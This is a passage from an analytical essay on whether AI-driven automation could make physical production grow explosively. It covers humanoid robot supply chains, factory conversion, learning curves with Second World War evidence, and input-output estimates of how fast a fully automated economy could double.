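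Reducer production can grow because the gears have to be accurate only to micrometres, which is demanding but far easier than the nanometre accuracy of chip manufacturing, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting low profits, often in the same industrial areas as the robot makers they supply. But according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, suppliers of many of the most expensive parts are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production.

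Denain and Rivière expect present expansion plans to supply enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. They think reducer output could rise 10 to 30 times if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million. Binder cites this second range in support of his own results, but it accounts only for the supply of reducers. Once they include the time needed to build factories, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

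These lower figures are more convincing than the 10 to 30 million from historical comparisons, because they allow for the year or so when companies would have few new factories or extra parts. Ten million humanoids working around the clock at human speed could do the work of about 44 million people. That would be a huge new industry, but the robots would still do only a few per cent of the world's physical labour.

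Some shortages would depend on where a company was. The compact motors in robot joints use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. In 2025 China began to require licences to export some types, so a manufacturer elsewhere could run short even if the world had enough. Importing countries can also restrict trade. In July 2026 US regulators put advanced robots made abroad on a list of restricted equipment, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026). Nearly all humanoids are now made in China, and new factories in the West take two years or more, so a country that shut out Chinese robots would probably start its own expansion later.

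### Converting the car industry

A faster route might be to use existing factories. Shulman has argued for this, and Todd offers a rough calculation. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total mass of 135 billion kilograms. If the industry converted half of that capacity to making 80-kilogram robots, it could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that rate in less than five years.

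But mass is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Stamping a car door uses far more metal than cutting a set of precise gears, but probably takes much less work per kilogram. Using floor space instead, Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make just under one robot per square metre a year, while car factories make just over one car. At those rates, converting the entire car industry would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. They based the robot figure mainly on the production target for one small factory in Oregon, reduced by 40%, so a mature industry might do better.

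Companies that converted vehicle factories to make robots could keep the buildings, the power connections, many of the workers, and the suppliers of metal, wiring and electronics. Conversion can also be quick. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. But that factory still made vehicles, and making robots would require different machinery for much of the work.

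It would also need parts that carmakers don't have. 840 million humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need about 1,700 times as many of these reducers as the world makes today. If each robot carried enough battery to run for eight hours at the 300 watts Todd assumes, they would need about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries in total, roughly what the world produces in a year. Robots in factories could plug in or swap batteries, but there is no such easy substitute for reducers.

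Todd says his estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and he warns that a single part, such as a sensor, could delay everything. Without car factories, he calculates, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. He guesses that AI smarter than people could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, but he doesn't base this on a calculation.

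An industrial explosion could begin with far fewer than a billion robots. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year if factories run continuously. Producing 10 million humanoids a year by the end of the third year could come close to that number, but 1.5 to 3 million a year would fall well short unless fixed arms and wheeled machines did much of the work.

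Once a few million robots exist, they could help assemble more robots, make their parts and build the factories. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that it shouldn't seem strange for construction to increase a hundredfold or a thousandfold, because the number of builders would rise too. The world's 8 billion people build far more than 10 million people did with stone axes.

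## How far do costs fall as production grows?

For many manufactured products, cost falls by 5% to 25% each time the total number ever made doubles. At 20% per doubling, a robot that costs $100,000 now would cost between $10,000 and $15,000 once cumulative output had grown a thousandfold. Binder's calculation works without any such fall, but the stronger claim that growth itself would keep speeding up depends on one.

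### Larger plants and longer experience

Economies of scale arise when a bigger plant makes each unit more cheaply. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb, the six-tenths rule, that the cost of a tank or reactor rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity. A tank that holds twice as much costs about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6), so each litre of capacity costs 24% less. This is mostly because a tank's volume grows faster than its surface area, which determines how much steel it needs. The saving ends at the largest tank that engineers can build or transport, because a company that needs more capacity then has to buy a second tank at full price.

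Learning depends on how much an industry has made in total, whatever the size of its plants. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers simplify the design, and suppliers improve their parts. Unlike economies of scale, these savings can continue when production slows. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes an armoured car that Ford built during the Second World War. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour hours needed to build each car kept falling.

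### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed a formula for learning that economists now call Wright's law:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

The exponent b determines how quickly cost falls as N grows. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

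Suppose a robot costs $100,000 when manufacturers have made 50,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. The table shows the cost over ten doublings of cumulative production. In the last column, $5,000 of the cost is raw material that never gets cheaper, and only the rest follows Wright's law.

| Doublings | Robots made so far | Cost | Cost with $5,000 of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
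| 1 | 100,000 | $80,000 | $81,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | $64,000 | $65,800 |
| 4 | 800,000 | $41,000 | $43,900 |
| 6 | 3.2 million | $26,200 | $29,900 |
| 8 | 12.8 million | $16,800 | $20,900 |
| 10 | 51.2 million | $10,700 | $15,200 |

The robot's cost falls to the $30,000 that Binder assumes after two or three million units, which manufacturers might make within a few years of a surge in demand. But this depends heavily on the learning rate. After ten doublings of cumulative production, the robot would cost $35,000 at a learning rate of 10% and less than $5,000 at 26%.

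Materials probably set a floor below $5,000 on a robot's cost. If an 80-kilogram robot cost as much per kilogram to manufacture as a car, it would cost only about $530. Magnets and chips are more expensive than car steel, but raw materials would still matter little until robots became very cheap.

Material costs matter much more for a product whose cost is already mostly materials. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts technologies with commodities such as coal. Engineers can learn to build a power station more cheaply, but its owner still has to buy the coal. Materials may be coming to dominate the cost of solar modules too. PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* attributes recent price rises mainly to the costs of silver, polysilicon, glass, aluminium, and water and energy. The minimum set by material costs could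 also fall, though, because much of the price of metal comes from mining and refining it, and robots would do that work too.

### Solar modules, batteries and cars

Solar modules have the best long record. ITRPV (2026), an annual industry roadmap, finds a learning rate of 26% between 1976 and 2025. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7%. Cumulative shipments rose from 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2003 to 3,178 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is ten doublings in 22 years.

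The learning rate depends heavily on the years chosen. Measured only from 2006, the same roadmap's rate is 40.8%, probably in part because prices were well above their long-term trend in the mid-2000s. The rate is also based on market prices, not production costs. Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules in 2025 but shipped only 706, and a glut of that size pushes prices down even if production costs don't fall. At the end of 2025 the average price was 9 cents a watt, about a cent higher than a year earlier. ITRPV attributes the rise mainly to China's halt on building further excess capacity.

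The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell by 8% in a year even though battery metals became more expensive, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) puts the total fall since 2010 at 93%, from an inflation-adjusted $1,474 per kilowatt-hour. The learning rate also depends on how much cumulative output grew over those fifteen years. It would be 23% if output grew a thousandfold and 33% if it grew a hundredfold.

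The clearest evidence for cars comes from Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. Recent cars provide much less evidence, because manufacturers have already made so many that doubling cumulative production again takes decades, and because each generation adds safety equipment and electronics.

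The same is true of steel, cement and most other things an industrial explosion would need in bulk. Suppose an industry has already made thirty times its present annual output. If its output then doubled every year, to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times today's, its cumulative output would take four years to double. A young industry such as humanoid robots would double its cumulative output within a year. So even in a very fast expansion, the early savings would come mostly from new products.

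### Does production lower costs, or does time?

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that production causes the fall. Research or better tools from other industries might lower costs, and lower prices would then attract more buyers and raise production. The cause matters because costs will fall much faster in an economy that expands ten times faster if production drives them down, but not if they fall over time regardless of how much is produced.

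*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several formulas for predicting costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible past date, it fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production, was almost as good. A formula based only on annual output, representing pure economies of scale, did slightly worse over short periods.

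Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production in most industries grows exponentially. If cost falls at a rate m per year and cumulative output grows at a rate g, the data will fit Wright's law with b = m/g, whatever made the cost fall. A product whose cost falls by 10% a year purely because of outside research, and whose cumulative output doubles every two years, will show a learning rate of 19% even if its makers have learned nothing from making it.

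Nagy and colleagues explain that the two laws would give different forecasts if production growth suddenly sped up. If solar production, which was then doubling about every three years, started growing faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same pace as before under Moore's. An industrial explosion would be such a speed-up, but the database had too few examples to test which law would hold. A later forecasting study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

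These forecasts were also very uncertain. For residential solar electricity in 2030, Nagy and colleagues predicted 2 cents a kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### The evidence from the Second World War

American war production comes much closer to an experiment. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, largely regardless of price, so lower costs did not cause production to rise. Orders also surged and then fell away, so researchers can separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time.

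Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first gives the monthly hours of labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gives an early and a late cost for 523 military products, and the third tracks contract prices in branches of the War Department. They estimated how much costs fell as experience grew, and how much they fell each month regardless of experience. The learning rates in the table are converted from their exponents.

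| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time contributed roughly equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. This is good evidence that production lowers costs. It is also evidence that ordinary learning rates overstate the effect, by more than a third in two of the three datasets. The contract prices are the weakest evidence of the three. The effect of experience on them disappeared when the researchers let the time trend differ between branches. The researchers had also left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices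 rose during the war. Manufacturers had been making these goods for a long time and had much less to learn.

Labour per unit fell far faster than total cost, partly because most of the labour data come from the aircraft industry, which was young and improving quickly. Another possible reason is that factories bought more machinery. Lafond and colleagues cite research on Liberty cargo ships, long a favourite example of learning, that found labour productivity rose mostly because the shipyards had more equipment. An automated economy would gain less from such savings because it would also have to build the extra equipment.

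Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied American aircraft plants in the same war. The government tended to give orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so a simple comparison of plants would confuse the effect of experience with the quality of the plant. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in demand for a whole class of aircraft, such as bombers, which depended on military strategy rather than on how good any one plant was. Each additional 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, and by considerably more in plants already close to full capacity.

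These plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, passed work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. An automated factory would have no absenteeism, and a capable AI would probably set up a production line from the start. Such a factory would therefore begin with some of the wartime gains, leaving less room to speed up later.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that the manufacturing sector's output for a given amount of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. A bomber plant could become steadily more efficient while manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. A sudden switch to making robots might have the same effect for a few years.

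### From cheaper robots to faster growth

Forethought's argument that robots would multiply faster and faster depends on robots becoming easier to make as manufacturers gain experience. Once they were twice as easy to make, the same robots and factories could produce twice as many in a year, so their growth rate would double. How soon that happens depends on how many times output must double to halve the cost.

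No trustworthy data exist for robots, so the research note uses figures from elsewhere. Halving the cost took one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, two to ten in energy and one to two and a half in computer hardware. The figure for the whole economy is three, a learning rate of 21%. Forethought bases its guess of one to five doublings for robots on this range. The whole-economy figure comes from research that counted spending on research and development instead of units made, so using it assumes that spending on robot research would double whenever the number of robots did.

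The next table shows what this would do to an economy whose robots double in one year at first. Thousandfold growth takes ten doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7% | 7.5 |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 10 |

If the first doubling takes a year and there is no learning to speed up later ones, the economy would grow a thousandfold in a decade. Learning at the economy's usual rate would cut that time by more than half. Whether the first doubling really takes a year therefore matters more than how quickly later ones shorten.

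The wartime evidence suggests the slower end of the range. Suppose a product's cumulative output doubles every three years and its cost falls by 20% each time, with half of the fall due to experience and half to time. If output began to double every year, each doubling would bring the full effect of experience but only a third of the effect of time. Cost would fall by about 14% per doubling, and halving it would take nearly five doublings instead of three. But "time" in these studies covers everything that doesn't depend on making the product, including research, which AI could speed up.

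A more serious weakness is that robots are only part of what an automated economy has to build. Forethought acknowledges that factories, machines or infrastructure could hold back growth if their costs fall more slowly than those of robots as production grows. If robots make up half the cost of everything the economy needs to reproduce itself, and nothing else gets cheaper, halving the cost of robots would raise the growth rate by only a third. Even if robots were free, the growth rate would only double.

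Forethought also extends the calculation to 100 trillion humanoids, the most it thinks sunlight could power and about a billion times as many as existed in 2025. The number of robots would then be doubling every few days if learning were slow, every few hours if learning matched the economy's usual rate, and in less than a second if learning were fast. No machine could build another in under a second, so the formula must stop working at some point during those thirty doublings, but the historical data don't show where.

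### Chip plants and nuclear reactors

Some industries are efficient only at a very large scale. A modern chip plant costs many billions of dollars, and *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, which holds that this cost doubles about every four years. A plant with a hundredth of the usual output would cost more than a hundredth as much, because it would still need at least one of each machine, and a single machine can process thousands of wafers a day.

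A self-reproducing economy would therefore have to start with a chip industry of roughly the present size, or buy its chips from one. It couldn't begin as a small cluster of workshops that makes everything it uses. This limits where an industrial explosion could start more than how fast it could go. An economy that already has dozens of chip plants can add more much as it adds any other factory, but a small country could not do this on its own.

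The cost of nuclear power has risen with experience. American reactors completed in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those completed around 1970. French reactors also became more expensive, though by less. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, designs grew larger and more complicated, and builders assembled much of each plant on site. Lafond and colleagues mention a more general explanation for slow learning. When the parts of a complex design depend on one another, engineers can't improve one without changing several others, so fewer of their experiments succeed.

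Robots have more in common with batteries and solar modules than with reactors. They are small, and factories can make millions of nearly identical copies and correct a fault in the next batch. But the robots would need mines, power lines, chip plants and factory buildings, and many of these are large projects that builders must adapt to each site. If those builders learned to cut costs as slowly as nuclear builders have, such projects would come to make up most of the cost of expansion, and cheaper robots would then do little to speed it up.

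## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

A fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double in nine months to 1.2 years if it reinvested everything it made. If people consumed a little under half of the output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. Both ranges come from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which contains the detailed calculation behind his essay. They are the shortest possible doubling times for steady growth with those methods, and a real economy could grow much more slowly.

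### An economy with two products

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and materials and has free labour. A machine can work either in a factory, where it turns 10 tonnes of materials into one new machine each year, or in a mine, where it produces 10 tonnes of materials a year. One machine in ten wears out every year.

Suppose this economy has 100 machines, 50 in factories and 50 in mines. Each year the mines produce 500 tonnes, exactly what the factories need to make 50 machines. Ten old machines wear out over the same year, so the economy gains 40, a growth rate of 0.4 a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the factory, the economy doubles every 1.7 years (0.69/0.4).

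With any other split, the economy would grow more slowly. With 80 machines in factories and 20 in mines, the mines would supply only 200 tonnes, enough for 20 new machines, and most of the factory machines would stand idle. With 80 in mines and 20 in factories, the factories would make only 20 machines, and 600 tonnes of materials would go unused. After wear, the economy would gain only 10 machines in either case.

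A fully automated economy grows fastest with a particular mix of industries, so the calculation has to find the growth rate and the mix together. This maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann rate, depends on the inputs that go into each product, the equipment needed to make it, and how quickly that equipment wears out.

The same reasoning works for hundreds of industries, with the numbers arranged in tables, or matrices:

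- x lists how much each industry produces in a year.
- A contains the recipes, meaning how much of each product an industry uses up per unit of output.
- B contains the capital needs, meaning how much of each product an industry must have in place as equipment or buildings per unit of yearly output.
- D contains depreciation, meaning how much of each product an industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, again per unit of output.

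If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, all output goes to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In the example, the 50 new machines replace the 10 that wore out and add 40 to the stock of 100 (50 = 10 + 0.4 × 100). All 500 tonnes of materials go into making machines.

This is an eigenvalue problem, meaning that the equation has solutions only for particular values of g, each with its own mix of industries x. If every industry depends on the others, directly or indirectly, only one solution has all of them producing a positive amount. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with no negative entries. That solution gives the maximum growth rate, which is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)^(−1)B, where I is the identity matrix. In the example the eigenvalue is 2.5, so g is 0.4.

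### Recipes for the American economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, he came within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that the recipes in these tables stay accurate for several years in an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

Binder takes the recipes from the 2017 tables, which he divides into 398 industries. He takes capital needs and depreciation from government accounts of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. He also adds roads, water systems and public power companies, because private industry couldn't run without them. This raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

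With free labour and plants running as they do now, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

The fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of industries from today's. Once Binder includes the cost of robots and computing, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. The share of primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, grows elevenfold. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Binder warns that these shares are calculated at current prices, which would change as the economy did.

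### Running machines for longer

Utilization is how much of the time existing equipment actually runs. Binder compares four levels:

- **Current.** Plants run as they did when the government surveyed them.
- **Full production.** No machine sits idle during the hours that plants already staff.
- **Emergency.** Every plant works day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
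- **Nonstop.** Every plant runs all 168 hours of the week with no stops at all.

The table shows the maximum annual growth rate at each level. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it, and the last row shows growth after people have consumed part of the output.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
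| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency and nonstop levels. Robots could change tools faster than human crews, and engineers could design factories for continuous operation, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would still need to cool. In the fourth row, these levels give growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 a year, or doubling times of 1.2 years and nine months.

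Longer hours raise the growth rate more than proportionally if no more machines wear out each year. If the machines in the two-product economy ran twice as long, 100 of them would make 100 new ones a year. The growth rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 if still only 10 wore out, and to 0.8 if twice as many did.

Binder assumes that equipment ages at the same rate however hard it works. This is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which mostly weather and corrode, but less so for machines with moving parts. He calculates that if all wear increased with use, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at the emergency level and 0.09 lower at the nonstop level. These changes are small, so the results don't depend much on this assumption.

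The nonstop figures are also harder to believe because they assume that construction can run around the clock. In Binder's data, construction runs 40 hours a week, so every crane and excavator would have to do more than four times as much work. Robots could work all night, but many machines on a building site have to wait for one another. Construction makes up almost a fifth of the fastest-growing economy, and part of the jump from 0.79 to 1.26 must come from this assumption.

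### Paying for robots and computing

Binder replaces human labour by adding one industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four workers, who each cost about $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for each dollar it now spends annually on physical labour.

Both the robots and the AI that replaces office workers need computing power. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing might match a human brain. Carlsmith's central figure is a thousand trillion operations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre's building, cooling, power supply and network.

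Because a person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server could replace about 130 workers. That adds about 5 cents of data centre investment for each dollar of yearly wages. Together, the robots and computing needed to replace a dollar's worth of physical labour a year take a one-time investment of about 15 cents, which is why they lower the growth rate so little.

Binder then makes both ten times as expensive. At the emergency level, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 to 18 months. At current utilization, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. Binder's essay says a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. This is too strong, because the increase cuts the growth rate by about 40%. The economy would still double far faster than any economy has before.

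A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand, and the first AI that can do every job could be much less efficient than a brain. Binder accepts that AI needing a thousand times as much computing could slow growth a lot, but he expects the problem to be short-lived because the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling rapidly. That is plausible, but it depends on further technical progress, which his main calculation does not assume.

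### Poorer ores and dearer energy

As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer ores and drill for oil that is harder to reach. Binder represents this by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas companies need, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 at the emergency level. The rate would fall to 0.50 if they needed five times as much capital, and to 0.17, a doubling time of about four years, if they needed twenty times as much. Oil and gas cause most of this fall. Metal ores matter much less because mining them is a small part of the economy.

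Binder intends the doubling of capital to also cover replacing fossil fuels with cleaner power. But his separate calculation for a fully electrified economy, which uses costs projected for 2030, gives lower growth rates of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Neither figure includes construction lags. The doubling times of nine months to 1.2 years therefore apply to an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels for its first few doublings. Binder puts the doubling time "closer to two years than one" for an economy that gives up fossil fuels at today's costs.

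### Waiting for factories

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant producing anything, during which the materials cannot help make more machines. If new machines in the two-product economy waited six months before starting work, its growth rate would fall from 0.40 to about 0.33 a year. A faster-growing economy loses more output by waiting. If the machines also ran for twice as long without wearing out faster, the same six-month lag would cut growth from 0.90 to 0.63 a year.

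Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually until just before a factory opens, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. The year he assumes is longer than that, but shorter than many factories take today.

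Growth would still be rapid with much longer lags. With an average wait of two years for buildings, which means they take four years to construct, and six months for equipment, the growth rate at the emergency level is 0.46 a year before any increase in mining costs. At that rate the economy doubles in a year and a half. Binder later gave each industry its own lags, based on data about real projects, and got 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method. So his rough treatment of lags does not seem to have inflated the result.

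### How much people consume

An economy that people own would not reinvest everything. To estimate how much they might consume, Binder uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) ÷ θ

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's results match a ρ of 0.10 and a θ of 1.5. At the nonstop level, (0.95 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5 gives a growth rate of 0.57 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. At the emergency level, the economy grows at 0.32 a year and doubles in 2.2 years.

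Estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average was 1.35 and the most common answer was 1. With nonstop utilization, a θ of 2 would lower growth from 0.57 to about 0.43, which is a smaller effect than changing utilization has.

The assumption that a planner runs the economy matters more, because owners might prefer to consume most of the output, as Americans do now. If they reinvested only a quarter of what was left after replacing worn-out equipment, an economy that could grow at 0.59 a year would grow at about 0.15 and take nearly five years to double.

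Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. He compares two countries of equal size whose economies could both grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second within two years. This is a good reason to expect rival countries to reinvest heavily, but the argument is weaker if one country is already far ahead or if rivals agree to restrain themselves.

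People would still gain a lot in an economy that reinvested heavily. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services going to people.

### Other rich countries

American recipes might be unusually well suited to fast growth, so Binder repeats the calculation, assuming free labour, for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany has the lowest growth rate, 0.39 a year, which means a doubling time of 1.8 years. Japan's rate is 0.50 and France's is 0.68. The average is 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. It excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose rates look far too high. Multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, and the British capital data appear faulty.

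These tables have only 45 industries and put the American rate at 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so the rates for the other countries may also be slightly too low. The comparison shows that the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the United States, but it can't reveal a mistake in the method, because every country's figure uses the same one. China, a likely place for an industrial explosion to begin, is missing because Binder couldn't find reliable data. He expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

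### Production methods for cheap labour

American companies chose production methods suited to high wages and low interest rates. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. Capital, meanwhile, would become extremely valuable because it could double within a year. He therefore repeats the calculation using existing or past production methods that suit these new prices. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

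A fully automated economy would not need the things that companies buy only because they employ people. A mining company, for example, rents offices, runs a payroll department and buys trucks with cabs for drivers. Binder goes through the tables and removes such purchases, or reduces them where only part of a purchase is for people. He is more confident in this step than in the others, though he still has to guess how much legal and accounting work an automated company would need. With faster construction as well, the growth rate reaches 0.88 a year at the emergency level, a doubling time of about nine months.

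Better management adds less. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes that half of the gain comes from saving labour, which would be worth little once labour was cheap.

Shorter-lived capital could help more. When interest rates are about 5%, it makes sense to pay extra for a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow a billionfold in that time, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Builders would do better to make cheaper machines and lighter buildings and replace them sooner. Engineers would have to work out how much this could save. Binder's more ambitious scenario uses estimates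 for each type of capital that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced without measurements, and he is not sure that builders could achieve them.

Companies could also use more labour and less machinery. Economists have measured how readily companies do this when wages change slightly, and Binder applies those measurements to a fall in labour costs of more than 90%. He warns that the results "should not be taken too seriously". He seems to trust this step and the one about the durability of capital least. With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 to 1.41 a year, and the economy doubles in about six months.

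Binder gets a similar result from historical data, without guessing how companies would respond to cheap labour. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines. This made each worker more productive but increased the capital needed to produce each tonne of steel. An economy that could manufacture its workers might grow faster with older steel mills, which need less capital.

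He finds 97 products similar enough to their older versions to compare. He then uses a computer program to choose the best recipe for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each recipe comes with that year's other methods, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 construction methods. Robots and computers always come from 2017. If he allows only products he can compare by weight or energy content, and removes the offices, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, or seven to eight months per doubling. If he also allows all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived capital, the rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84, or less than five months per doubling.

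The slower of these two results is more convincing. Many of the other products are machines, which Binder can compare only by inflation-adjusted price, and a machine from 1987 may not do the same job as a modern one at the same adjusted price. Older plants also polluted more. Some of the extra equipment in a modern steel mill controls pollution, but the tables don't count cleaner air as output. Binder also has not recalculated how quickly these older recipes would use up ores and fuels, so the range of four to eight months is much less certain than the original figure of about a year.

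### How far to trust the tables

The tables measure flows in dollars, but growth depends on physical amounts. A product's price doesn't affect the calculated growth rate as long as all buyers pay the same price. If materials in the two-product economy cost $100 a tonne instead of $1, the tables would show a hundred times as many dollars of materials going into each machine and coming out of each mine, and the growth rate would still be 0.4. Errors arise when buyers pay different prices. An aluminium smelter usually pays less for electricity than a small workshop, so a dollar of electricity represents more power at the smelter.

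A bigger problem is that the tables treat everything an industry makes as one product, so they can't show a shortage of one specialised machine. They cover 398 industries, but figures for total capital exist for only about 70 broad groups, so each industry is assigned its group's average. Chips are a likely place for a hidden shortage. Binder doubts that they would limit steady growth, because they make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. But he acknowledges that he hasn't studied chip production in detail and could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

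Fixed recipes make the result too low in one respect. A company that can choose between two methods can always keep the old one, so more choice can't reduce the maximum growth rate. But the recipes come from an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. They don't show whether a maker of machine tools could expand sixteenfold in four years without quality falling or equipment sitting idle for lack of parts.

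Binder also leaves out foreign trade. The economy he models makes everything it needs by American methods, including products that the United States now mostly imports. This is a natural assumption for the world, which has nobody to import from. It would be safe for a single country only if that country could make every essential part itself or count on other countries to sell it the rest.

The analysis also leaves out the costs and benefits of research, so Binder calls the result a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects rapid technical progress. The result is an upper limit only on what existing methods can do.

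Binder tests most of the unfavourable assumptions separately, but together they would slow growth much more. At the emergency level, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Switching to solar power with batteries might lower it by a further 40%, to about 0.26, and construction lags might reduce it to 0.24. If people then consumed half of the output, the economy would grow at 0.12 a year and take about six years to double. This calculation is rough because the effects would not simply multiply. It gives growth about four times as fast as today's, which would be extraordinary but well short of the tenfold increase that would count as transformative.

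None of these figures measures how likely such growth is. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks we learn "very little about its likelihood" from it. That is fair, because the tables don't cover what owners and governments would choose. Binder's rates also apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, which today's economy would need several years to reach.

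### A simpler estimate

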